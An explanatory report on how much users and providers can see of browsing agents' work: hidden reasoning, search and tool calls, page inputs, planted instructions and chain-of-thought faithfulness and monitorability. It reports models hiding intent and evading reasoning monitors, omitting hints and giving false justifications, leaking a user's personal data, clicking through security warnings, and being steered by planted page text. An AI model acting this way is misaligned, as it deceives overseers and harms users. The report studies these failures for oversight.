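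The best argument for hiding a model's reasoning from users is that this helps keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. A company can search the reasoning for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive someone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI also found that if developers directly apply strong supervision to the reasoning, a model can learn to hide its intent and continue to misbehave. If users could read everything, they would complain about strange or offensive passages. The company might then train the model to produce more pleasant reasoning, which would be less useful for catching misbehavior.

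A company can show users a model's reasoning without training on their reactions to it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* refers to the company's commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, which it could keep while still showing that reasoning. Customer complaints about the reasoning would make this harder, so hiding it has some value as a precaution.

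How useful hidden reasoning is for oversight depends on how well monitoring works, and recent results are worse than earlier ones. In early 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. No model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, which suggested that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, scored 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. When a prompt told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Astra's predecessor.

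OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its monitors could use Astra's reasoning, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

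OpenAI hid Astra's reasoning from users, but the reasoning still became harder to monitor. Forkast links the change to the model's architecture, which doesn't depend on who can read the reasoning. Hiding reasoning may therefore protect it from one kind of pressure while monitoring gets worse for other reasons. Still, the monitoring argument for hiding reasoning is stronger than the copying argument, because users also benefit if a provider catches a misbehaving agent.

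### The case for letting users see it

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written when o1 came out, Willison (2024) objected as a developer that hiding how a model had evaluated a prompt "feels like a big step backwards". His objection is stronger for browsing agents because they can submit forms and spend money in the user's name.

The provider can read the model's hidden reasoning. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from a US think tank, describes how OpenAI monitors GPT-5's reasoning in real use for signs of deception and harmful intent. Such a monitor would be unlikely to flag the hotel run, because the model wasn't deceiving anyone when it relied on a filter that had disappeared. The user is most likely to care about that mistake but can't read the reasoning.

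*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), a position paper on services that charge for hidden work, proposes that providers make secure commitments about what their systems did, so that outsiders can check later that nobody altered the record. Providers would also offer verifiable summaries and an interface for audits, while keeping confidential details private. These measures could show a user that a summary matched the stored record, but not that the agent had understood the booking page correctly.

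### Models with readable reasoning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware can read and save all of its reasoning. Some companies also show raw reasoning in their own apps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared seven providers as of March 2026 and found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed users the raw text, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries.

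OpenAI also has open-weight models, called gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning is readable. It still advises developers not to show this reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions. It recommends showing them a summary that a second model has checked. Hiding the reasoning would do little to prevent copying, since competitors can download gpt-oss and generate as much reasoning as they like.

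When a consumer product is built on an open-weight model, the product's developer decides how much of the reasoning to show, rather than the company that trained the model. The product may therefore show no more than ChatGPT does. People who run such a model themselves can read all of its reasoning, but they also have to set up the browser and the harness.

### Whether the same reasons cover tool calls

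Tool calls are easier to disclose than reasoning. Providers already send them to developers in readable form, because a harness must be able to read a call to carry it out.

In one of Google Cloud's examples, a user asks the model to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model's first call shows that the flight is delayed and leaves at 12 PM, and its second call books a taxi for 10 AM. Each call comes with a block of encrypted reasoning. Someone who saw only the two calls and the flight result could confirm that the taxi was booked for the right time.

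Most arguments for hiding reasoning are much weaker for calls like these. Long records of calls could help a competitor train an agent, but competitors can already collect them by using the models as developers. Calls can contain personal information, but in a consumer's run most of it is the user's own, and the provider can remove passwords or private instructions. The argument about monitoring hardly applies, because a model can't make a payment look more acceptable by phrasing the click differently, and companies already train their models on which actions to take.

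For the hotel search, the user would need the page that came back after the sort as well as a list of calls. The booking site sent that page to a browser working for the user, and showing it would reveal none of the model's reasoning.

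## Searches, tool calls and page content that the user does not see

In 2025, a ChatGPT user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the app had stopped showing most of its web searches. Only the first search appeared while a reasoning model worked on an answer, and the user could not tell whether later ones had happened. In replies to the thread, *Hidden browsing when using reasoning models*, one person still saw searches and site visits. Another, in Germany, saw the results of the first search, but after that only what ChatGPT was looking for. A third recommended the iPhone or Mac app, where the display worked.

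### Searches and the pages they return

ChatGPT now shows more of what its searches return. For *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), the search-marketing firm RESONEO captured 1,249 answers in July 2026, along with the data that OpenAI's servers sent to the browser. The panel behind the "Sources" button listed every page the searches returned. Nearly nine in ten of those pages were under "More" at the bottom of the panel, and the answer did not cite them. According to Searchable, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, the number of pages ChatGPT shows as consulted rose overnight on 8 August 2026, from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer.

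The searches are harder to find. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the Sources view as a list of cited pages and other relevant links, and does not mention a list of search terms. In August 2026, a blogger examined one account's network traffic and found the searches in the model's tool calls. A separate field that had listed them disappeared that week, according to *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*. The 2025 complaint is therefore partly out of date, because users can look up the pages, but they may need their browser's developer tools to see every search. These captures cover ChatGPT's ordinary web search, and the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work may behave differently.

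The Sources panel also doesn't show which pages the model read. In RESONEO's sample, ChatGPT opened only about one in 80 of the listed pages, and for the typical answer it opened none. For unopened pages, the model usually had a title, an address and an extract of around 200 characters. RESONEO found that pages ChatGPT opens and then discards no longer leave any trace in the data.

A page can also influence an answer without being cited. In the blogger's capture, a question about customer-support software returned 221 entries, of which 84 were Reddit threads. The answer cited none of the threads. The blogger suspects that they shaped ChatGPT's opinions of the products, but acknowledges that network traffic cannot prove it.

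### Several calls behind one line

A single tool call can contain several searches or several clicks. The call for the support-software question contained four searches. Three were for prices, each on a different vendor's website, and the fourth was for Reddit discussions of six named products. The vendor searches included the number 30, and the Reddit search included 365. The blogger takes these numbers to be the maximum age of a result in days.

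If the app condensed this call to "Comparing support software", the user would not see that the model had put the six product names into the call before any results came back. A good product outside that list therefore had little chance of being considered. Search Engine Land reported a different sequence for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Instant. When asked about the best 3D printer, ChatGPT first searched for candidates and then looked up each printer separately. This sequence was also visible only in the conversation's code.

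A condensed line can also hide a failed search. In another of the blogger's captures, ChatGPT looked for a company's prices at profound.ai, but the company's address is tryprofound.com, and the search returned nothing. A broader search happened to find the right site, so the company still appeared in the answer.

The hidden search terms sometimes include a condition that the user didn't state in the request. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use saved memories and an approximate location when it rewrites a question into search terms. If someone has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". This is often helpful, but someone choosing a restaurant for a group of friends would want to know that ChatGPT had added "vegan".

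### Connected apps instead of the browser

The assistant may handle a request through a connected app instead of browsing, or it may use both. One of OpenAI's examples for ChatGPT Work combines a connected email account with a package-tracking website. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives a fixed order. Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it may use a browser, and it controls the rest of the screen only as a last resort.

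Anthropic calls connectors the fastest and most reliable option, and OpenAI also advises users to prefer a connected app if it supports the task. However, the work is harder to check because a connector returns data directly to the model, with no page to watch or screenshot. In the hotel example, a connected travel app might have returned the cancellation terms in a labeled field, so the agent would not have needed a filter. But if the app had covered only half the hotels near the station, the user could not have noticed the short list by looking at a results page.

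ChatGPT lists the site tools it uses in its built-in browser. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser does not mention a similar list for calls to connected apps.

### Checks by other models

Other models may also affect a run without appearing as steps in it. For example, ChatGPT checks sign-in pages for phishing. It also reviews every call to a site tool before it happens, including the information the tool would receive.

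Google Cloud describes the critic that approves or vetoes actions as part of auto browse, and Chrome has several other such checks. In the design Parker describes, a gating function selects the websites that are relevant to the task. The agent may read all of these but may click and type on only some. A classifier checks each page for text meant to manipulate the agent, and a fixed rule limits the addresses the model can generate to known, public ones. In December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version of the gating, which did not yet have the read-only category.

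Parker says that a work log details each of the agent's steps, but doesn't say whether the log includes vetoes and rejected websites, which could affect the result. If the gating function classified Hotel Linden's own website as irrelevant, the agent could not go there to check the cancellation terms. The user would see a recommendation based on the booking site alone and might assume that the agent hadn't tried to check further.

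### Why a screenshot may not match the model's input

A screenshot shows what a person would have seen on the page, but the model may have received something else. Kulikowski and More point out in *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide for web developers, that every way of reading a page misses some information. A screenshot shows where a button is but not what it will do, and the code may include a working button without identifying it as a button. Many agents therefore combine screenshots with the page's code and accessibility tree.

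The accessibility tree gives the name, role and state of each element, but *Building Browser Agents* (2025) warns that its quality depends on the website's accessibility work, which is often incomplete. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) cites a survey that found detectable accessibility failures on 95.9% of the top million home pages. Not all of these failures would mislead an agent, but missing and vague labels are among the most serious for people who use screen readers, and agents read the same labels.

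*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test in which the web consultancy MERJ deliberately gave two buttons on a page misleading ARIA labels. An ARIA label is a name in the page's code that screen readers announce, and it does not change the caption on the screen. MERJ asked agents to save a document and recorded which buttons they clicked and whether the document was saved. One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

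Someone looking at a screenshot of that page would see an ordinary "Cancel" button and no reason for the mistake. The test was one of 100 that MERJ built, and it doesn't measure how often real websites have labels this bad. Zecchini cautions that the results apply to particular versions of the agents, since agents changed considerably during the research, which began in November 2025.

Agents can also miss things that are obvious on the screen. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that when the button in a banner advertisement was just part of the image, no agent clicked it in ten runs per model. When the researchers laid a real button element over the image, the agents that read the page's code began to click it, but OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots, still did not.

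A similar mismatch could affect the hotel filter. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a study of accessibility problems, lists among other failures a checkbox that is checked on the page but unchecked in the accessibility tree. The reverse would be worse for the hotel search. If the booking site cleared the "Free cancellation" box but the tree still listed it as checked, an agent that relied on the tree would read the box as checked. The saved screenshot would show an empty box, and the user would conclude that the agent had overlooked it.

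Forms can contain hidden fields that neither the user nor the agent sees. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that these fields are missing from the accessibility tree, although the browser still submits them with the rest of the form.

### Truncated, blocked and cached pages

The extracts that ChatGPT receives from a search often come from the beginning of a page. For a hotel, a 200-character extract might cover the name, the street and a sentence about the breakfast, but not the cancellation terms. When ChatGPT opens a page, its software first converts the code to plain formatted text. RESONEO found that pages larger than four megabytes do not reach the model at all, although few pages are that large.

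The text may also be old. RESONEO demonstrated this with a test page whose server inserted a new random code at each visit. ChatGPT fetched the page for one account, then returned the same code 22 minutes later to a request from an unrelated account in another country. The server recorded no second visit because ChatGPT had reused its stored copy.

RESONEO estimates that ChatGPT treats a copy of a page as fresh for about half an hour. After that, the next user still gets the old version while ChatGPT fetches a new one in the background. If nobody asks for the page, the copy can last for months. A researcher at another company, Oncrawl, found copies still in use more than 90 days after OpenAI's last visit to the site. Even a day-old copy could show an outdated hotel price. Old copies probably affect the cloud browser less because it operates websites directly, but a single run may use both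 search and the browser.

ChatGPT may answer without a new search. According to RESONEO, OpenAI's server settings describe a store of recent answers that ChatGPT can reuse for 24 hours if a new question is similar enough to an earlier one.

Blocked pages are easier to overlook because they leave a gap in the results. When a website blocks the cloud browser, OpenAI advises users to try another site or open the page themselves. If the agent moves on to another site, its comparison covers fewer offers, and the user will know this only if the agent mentions it. Searches can have similar gaps. RESONEO made ten requests for Reuters articles through OpenAI's developer interface. The model ran 47 searches restricted to the Reuters website, and none returned any results.

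### What agents did in privacy tests

Some hidden actions affect the user's privacy. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, ran 15 tests on each of eight agents in autumn 2025 and found 30 problems, with at least two in every agent. They counted only problems that a person using the agent's underlying browser directly would not have had. Seven of the 30 were that the agent required a model on someone else's servers, as nearly every consumer product does. Five of the tests found no problems in any agent.

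To test the agents' decisions, the researchers built a small online shoe shop. Each agent had to find the cheapest pair, and one of the links led to a page with an obstacle, such as a cookie banner, a faulty security certificate or a form that asked for personal details.

| What happened | Agents |
|---|---|
| Gave no warning about a known phishing address | ChatGPT agent, Comet, Nova Act, Project Mariner, Director, Browser Use |
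| Accepted all cookies in at least one version of the test | ChatGPT agent, Claude Computer Use, Nova Act, Browser Use |
| Opened a page with a faulty security certificate | Director, Browser Use |
| Gave a website personal details from an earlier chat | Claude Computer Use, Claude for Chrome, Director |
| Kept browser data for later runs without telling the user | Director |

Browser Use displayed the certificate warning, but its model, a version of Claude Sonnet, clicked through it to finish the task. ChatGPT agent accepted cookies only when the page hid its content until the agent responded to the cookie banner, though it could have found the price in the page's code without responding. Project Mariner, an experimental Google agent, told the user about the banner and asked what to do.

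The personal details in the test belonged to Sarah, an invented user from Madison, Wisconsin. Claude for Chrome gave websites her age and zip code only when it needed them to see the price. Claude Computer Use and Director also gave out her email address, password, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was already visible and the form only offered a discount. Director also gave out her credit card number. In one run, ChatGPT agent had no zip code, so it inferred one from its IP address and submitted it.

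The study measured what reached the websites but doesn't report whether the agents' step descriptions mentioned these disclosures. A line such as "Checking the price of dress shoes" would have been accurate in every case. The results are a year old. Perplexity has since fixed the missing phishing warning in Comet. OpenAI dismissed the same report about ChatGPT agent and has now withdrawn the product.

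### Instructions planted in a page

In these tests, the agents disclosed information because it was requested on a form. Web pages can also contain text written specifically to redirect an agent. The model receives the user's request and the page content together and cannot reliably tell which text it should follow. An instruction in a product review or advertisement may therefore change what the agent does next.

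A review can do little harm in an ordinary browser, because text cannot click a button or send an email. An agent that reads the review can do both, and it may be signed in to the user's accounts. Iqbal compares the agent to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using authority they lack.

Iqbal added attacks to 1,091 real webpages and tested two systems on them. One was a conventional planner, which gives the model the whole page at once, and 73.1% of the attacks got through. The other system, INTACT, gives the model one page element at a time, so text in a review cannot affect the decision about a checkout button. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and these could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Separating the elements disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks. The conventional planner was built for comparison and lacked the additional safeguards of products such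 as Gemini, so 73.1% is not an estimate of how often attacks on those products succeed.

Chrome withholds unrelated frames from the model, which removes some planted text. But outside companies also use scripts to write content directly into a page, and the browser treats that content as the website's own. Iqbal found that the browser misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements in this way across 1,270 real webpages.

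The user may be unable to see the planted text. RESONEO found that when ChatGPT opens a page, the model also receives text that the page's style rules hide from human visitors. A screenshot would not show this text. The step descriptions list what the agent did, usually without the reason, and even the model's reasoning may not include the text that influenced it.

The user's chance of noticing planted text depends on what it makes the agent do. If it leads to a payment or a message, the agent should ask for confirmation, and the user can see that the request is unrelated to the task. OpenAI says that text on a page or in a site tool does not count as the user's permission for such actions.

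A biased recommendation is harder to catch. Suppose a review on the booking site contained hidden text that made the agent favor Hotel Linden. The agent would open the hotel's page and recommend a room there. Chrome's critic would probably approve opening the page, since that fits the task and the critic never receives the review. The classifier that examines pages might catch the text, though Parker acknowledges that it cannot flag everything. No confirmation rule would apply, because the agent hasn't bought anything. The user would see "Checking Hotel Linden", the same line that would appear if the agent checked the hotel without the planted text.

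## Whether the stated reasoning matches what influenced the agent

If hidden text in a review steered an agent toward Hotel Linden, the agent might still cite only the low price in its raw reasoning. Researchers call an account of reasoning faithful to the degree that it reports what influenced the outcome. An account can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out something that influenced the outcome.

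### Where an account can lose information

Suppose the booking site shows a "Guest favorite" badge next to Hotel Linden, and the agent chooses the hotel because of it. The badge may never appear in the raw reasoning. The model generates that reasoning as text by doing arithmetic on huge sets of numbers, and nothing guarantees that the text includes everything that affected the choice.

Even if the reasoning mentions the badge, the summarizer may drop it. The final report may leave it out too, because the model writes the report as a new text and might mention only the price and the distance from the station.

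If providers showed users the raw reasoning, users could catch a poor summary or an incomplete report, but not an influence missing from the reasoning itself.

### The planted-cue test

Researchers usually plant an influence, because they can't simply look up which part of a page swayed a model. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one answer, such as a note that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, the cue was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. They usually measure faithfulness as the share of these switches where the reasoning mentions the cue.

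For example, a model answers 100 questions. When the cue is added, it switches to the suggested answer on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of those 40, a mention rate of 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the model didn't follow the cue, so there was no influence to mention. If a summarizer then kept 6 of the 10 mentions, someone who read only the summaries would learn about the cue in 6 of the 40 cases, or 15%.

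The rate alone doesn't show how often hidden influence occurs. In this example, the model follows the cue without mentioning it on 30 questions out of 100. A model that followed the cue only four times and mentioned it once would also score 25%, but it would have followed the cue without mentioning it only three times.

### Hints in quiz questions

The best-known early results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on multiple-choice questions with hints. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and gave it the answer. Averaged over all types of hint, when the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For the group of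 prompts that included the unauthorized access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on harder math and coding problems, where it would need its reasoning more. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

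In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test setups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

Both models are now old, and they were already an improvement on earlier ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o.

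How much of the reasoning reaches the final answer also matters to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, the models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

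| Hint-related words in the reasoning | Hint-related words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |

In more than half of these cases, someone who saw only the answer would have missed a hint that appeared in the reasoning. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The hint appeared in none of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

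Many of those answers were a single letter with no explanation, so part of the 55.4% reflects short answers. In a more troubling case, DeepSeek R1 answered a medical question about diabetes and urinary catheters. Its reasoning contained an argument for one option, but its answer gave a plausible medical explanation for the option in the hint, and that explanation appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A browsing agent could likewise report a sensible reason for choosing a hotel when that reason had no influence on the choice.

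Young's percentages depend heavily on the word search. The search can miss paraphrases, and listed words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, especially in reasoning thousands of words long. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint's wrong option, including any the model would have chosen without the hint. In related work, Young found that changing only the detection method can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

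*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a lower figure, 20.7%, for 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the share of all 1,908 ordinary trials in which the model's response mentioned the hint, whether or not the model followed it, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 25%. Across the main experiment, which also included trials with special instructions, models chose the hinted answer only about 22% of the time.

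In one example, Mehta asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 what GDP stands for and included a tag in the text that marked a wrong answer as verified. The model answered correctly without mentioning the tag. When Mehta asked afterwards, it replied that it had noticed the tag but knew the correct answer. The trial counts as a failure to mention a hint, even though the tag had no visible effect on the answer.

When Mehta later asked models about the hint, they said they had noticed it in 99.4% of ordinary trials. Mehta concludes that they deliberately left it out, but acknowledges that the question may have prompted them to agree. A different test supports that doubt. When Mehta instructed models to check for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. In another experiment, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed misleading hints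 more often. A user who tells an agent to list everything that influenced it may therefore get a list with false items, and perhaps a worse choice.

### Cues that arrive from a page or an app

In all these tests, the hint was part of the prompt. A browsing agent receives the user's request in its prompt, but almost everything it learns afterwards comes from tool results, including page text, search extracts and screenshots. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) directly compares hints in the prompt with hints in tool results, using FACE-Eval, the most relevant test for browsing.

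Each question in FACE-Eval invites the model to take a side, for example on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. A cue indicates which side the user would prefer. It can be a summary of the user's views or material from which the model has to infer them, such as emails, personal notes or browser history. The researchers either added the cue to the user's message or put the same text in the result of a tool call. They tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 combinations of question and cue, plus 100 questions without a cue.

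The criterion is stricter than in the quiz tests. It isn't enough for the reasoning to mention the user's views. It must state the decision to tailor the answer to them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether it did. If *c* is the share of answers that follow the cue, and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, then the share of unstated influence is:

*u* = *c*(1 − *v*)

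If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, the other 60% follow the cue without stating it. Their share of all answers, *u*, is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap in *v* ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The gap in *u* was smaller, between 3 and 21 points, partly because some models seldom followed cues from tools. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Both conditions would apply to an agent that infers a user's tastes from their browsing history.

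Each question has two sides, so some answers may match the user's preference by coincidence, even if the cue had no effect. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If models ignore cues from tools more often than cues from users, part of the gap in reporting arises because there was less influence to report.

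FACE-Eval also differs from a real browsing run. The researchers wrote the single tool call in advance, and the model only continued from the tool's result. The questions were about opinions and advice rather than purchases. The tests included no Claude or Gemini models and none of OpenAI's closed models. Using a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, changed the absolute figures but not the main patterns. The study doesn't establish why the gap exists.

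Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap in unstated influence between cues from tools and cues from the user. When models were told to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because they became worse at reporting cues from the user. GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models improved at reporting cues from tools. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

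Gema and colleagues also tested how much the raw reasoning helps an outside reader. They had GPT-5.6 Luna try to detect which answers a model had tailored to the user. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning slightly improved its score for cues in the user's message but did not clearly improve it for cues from tools. The weaker GPT-4o-mini benefited in both cases. Raw reasoning may therefore add little for a capable reader who wants to know whether something on a page affected the result.

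Shopping and booking sites contain many cues that could influence an agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a simulated shop for measuring how agents respond to them. The researchers randomly vary the page layout, product attributes and badges, then record which product the agent chooses. Comparing choices across many runs can reveal an influence without relying on the agent's stated reasoning, but a user with only one hotel recommendation can't tell whether the agent would have chosen that hotel without a badge on its listing.

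### From the reasoning to the summary

No published test measures how often the summaries in consumer products leave out an influence that the raw reasoning mentions. Researchers would need the summary and the raw reasoning from the same run, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* comes closest to a direct comparison. It recovered hidden reasoning and found it more detailed than the providers' summaries. It could not check the recovered text word for word against the original, so it relied partly on the text's length, which closely tracked the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. The comparison confirms that summaries lose detail, but it doesn't measure how often they omit important influences.

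Providers have both the full reasoning and the summaries, so they could run the planted-cue test on their own summaries. Outside researchers could run it by attaching a summarizer to an open-weight model, but the results would apply only to that summarizer.

### When the action differs from the reasoning

An agent can also act against its own reasoning. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) compared the reasoning and actions of agents that operate phone apps. Actions consistent with the reasoning were correct 73.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for inconsistent ones. In 66 of the 108 inconsistent cases the researchers examined, the agent performed a different type of action from the one in its reasoning.

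*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a more serious case. GPT-4.1, operating a computer, wrote in its reasoning that uploading sensitive files to a public shared space would conflict with privacy, and then started the upload.

A step description based on the reasoning could then be wrong. The live page or a screenshot is better evidence of what the agent did, while the reasoning is mainly useful for working out why.

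### Tasks that require written reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests make reasoning look less useful than it is because they confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text has to leave out most of a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that the hint test marked as unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures. With a larger reasoning budget, the models mentioned hints in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

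In FACE-Eval, higher reasoning effort reduced unstated influence for both GPT-OSS models, but not consistently for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is less useful to someone booking a hotel, because if the badge influenced the choice and the reasoning left it out, they can't learn that from the reasoning in either case.

The stronger reply comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), in which the evaluation organization METR asks whether a model's reasoning contains enough information to monitor the model in practice, even if it doesn't record every influence. METR compares reasoning to a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember things. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps should appear on it. A model doesn't need the scratchpad to use a quiz hint, because it can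 just choose the suggested letter. Anthropic acknowledged this limit of its own experiments with such hints.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about safety. They expect monitoring to remain useful for tasks hard enough to require reasoning, even if models reason less in text on other tasks. They also point out that when a model follows planted instructions, its written reasoning often shows this, for example by giving a website's instructions as the reason for transferring money.

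To find the cheapest refundable hotel room, the agent has to track prices and conditions across several pages, and much of this should appear in its reasoning. In the earlier example, the note "Refundable, since the filter is on" revealed the agent's false assumption. But a badge can affect the choice between two similar hotels without any written step. The reasoning is therefore more likely to help a user find a mistake in the agent's steps than a subtle bias.

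Some of OpenAI's 2025 monitoring tests used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that needs certain theorems, and checked whether a monitor could identify which steps the model had taken. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Results were good overall, but monitoring worked poorly in a test of whether models change their answers to please the user.

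OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The follow-up answers helped the monitor more when it could also read the model's new reasoning. A ChatGPT user can ask an agent why it chose a hotel but sees only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, so the user misses some of the benefit.

All of this assumes that models don't reshape their reasoning to hide things. OpenAI's early 2026 study tested a related ability, whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models mostly failed, and often kept failing after noting the failure in their reasoning.

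Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning and additional training reduced it. OpenAI took the low scores as reassuring, but GPT-6 Astra scored much higher later that year, so those scores no longer describe OpenAI's newer models. The test is also only a proxy for whether a model hides what influenced it, because a model that can write in lowercase on request will not necessarily hide a motive, and a model can omit an influence without being able to control its reasoning.

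### Accidental grading of the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores a model's attempts at a task, and the model learns to produce attempts that score well. If the grader also sees the reasoning, its scores can teach the model to hide its intent.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of some of its recent models during training, despite its policy against this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that received a draft of the disclosure, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI discovered the problem after building a system to detect such errors and using it to check earlier training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

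OpenAI concluded that the error probably did not substantially affect how well its monitors could use the reasoning. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' results on monitoring tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on those results, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

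Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the additional concern about releasing the models, but says the tests could miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts and the grader penalized only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while its results on monitoring tests stayed the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed such statements. The review also depends on trust in OpenAI, which did not publish all of its evidence.

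Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. While training Claude Mythos, it exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning to the training reward, and the same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that a smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

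Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning. Rewards based only on a model's final output can also change its reasoning. The reviewer thinks both effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

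## What people notice when they watch or review a run

A complete record of a run helps only if someone finds the mistake in it. In the hotel example, a reader can quickly spot the empty filter box because the table has six rows and the reader already knows from the surrounding text that there is an error. A real run can have dozens of steps, and the user doesn't know whether anything went wrong.

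Microsoft Research has tested how well people find such mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, who checked the work of Magentic-UI, a research browsing agent from Microsoft. Magentic-UI shows more than most consumer products do. It has a plan that users can edit, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live browser window, and saved screenshots that open from an icon next to the relevant action.

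### Errors in pizzas, recipes and aquarium tickets

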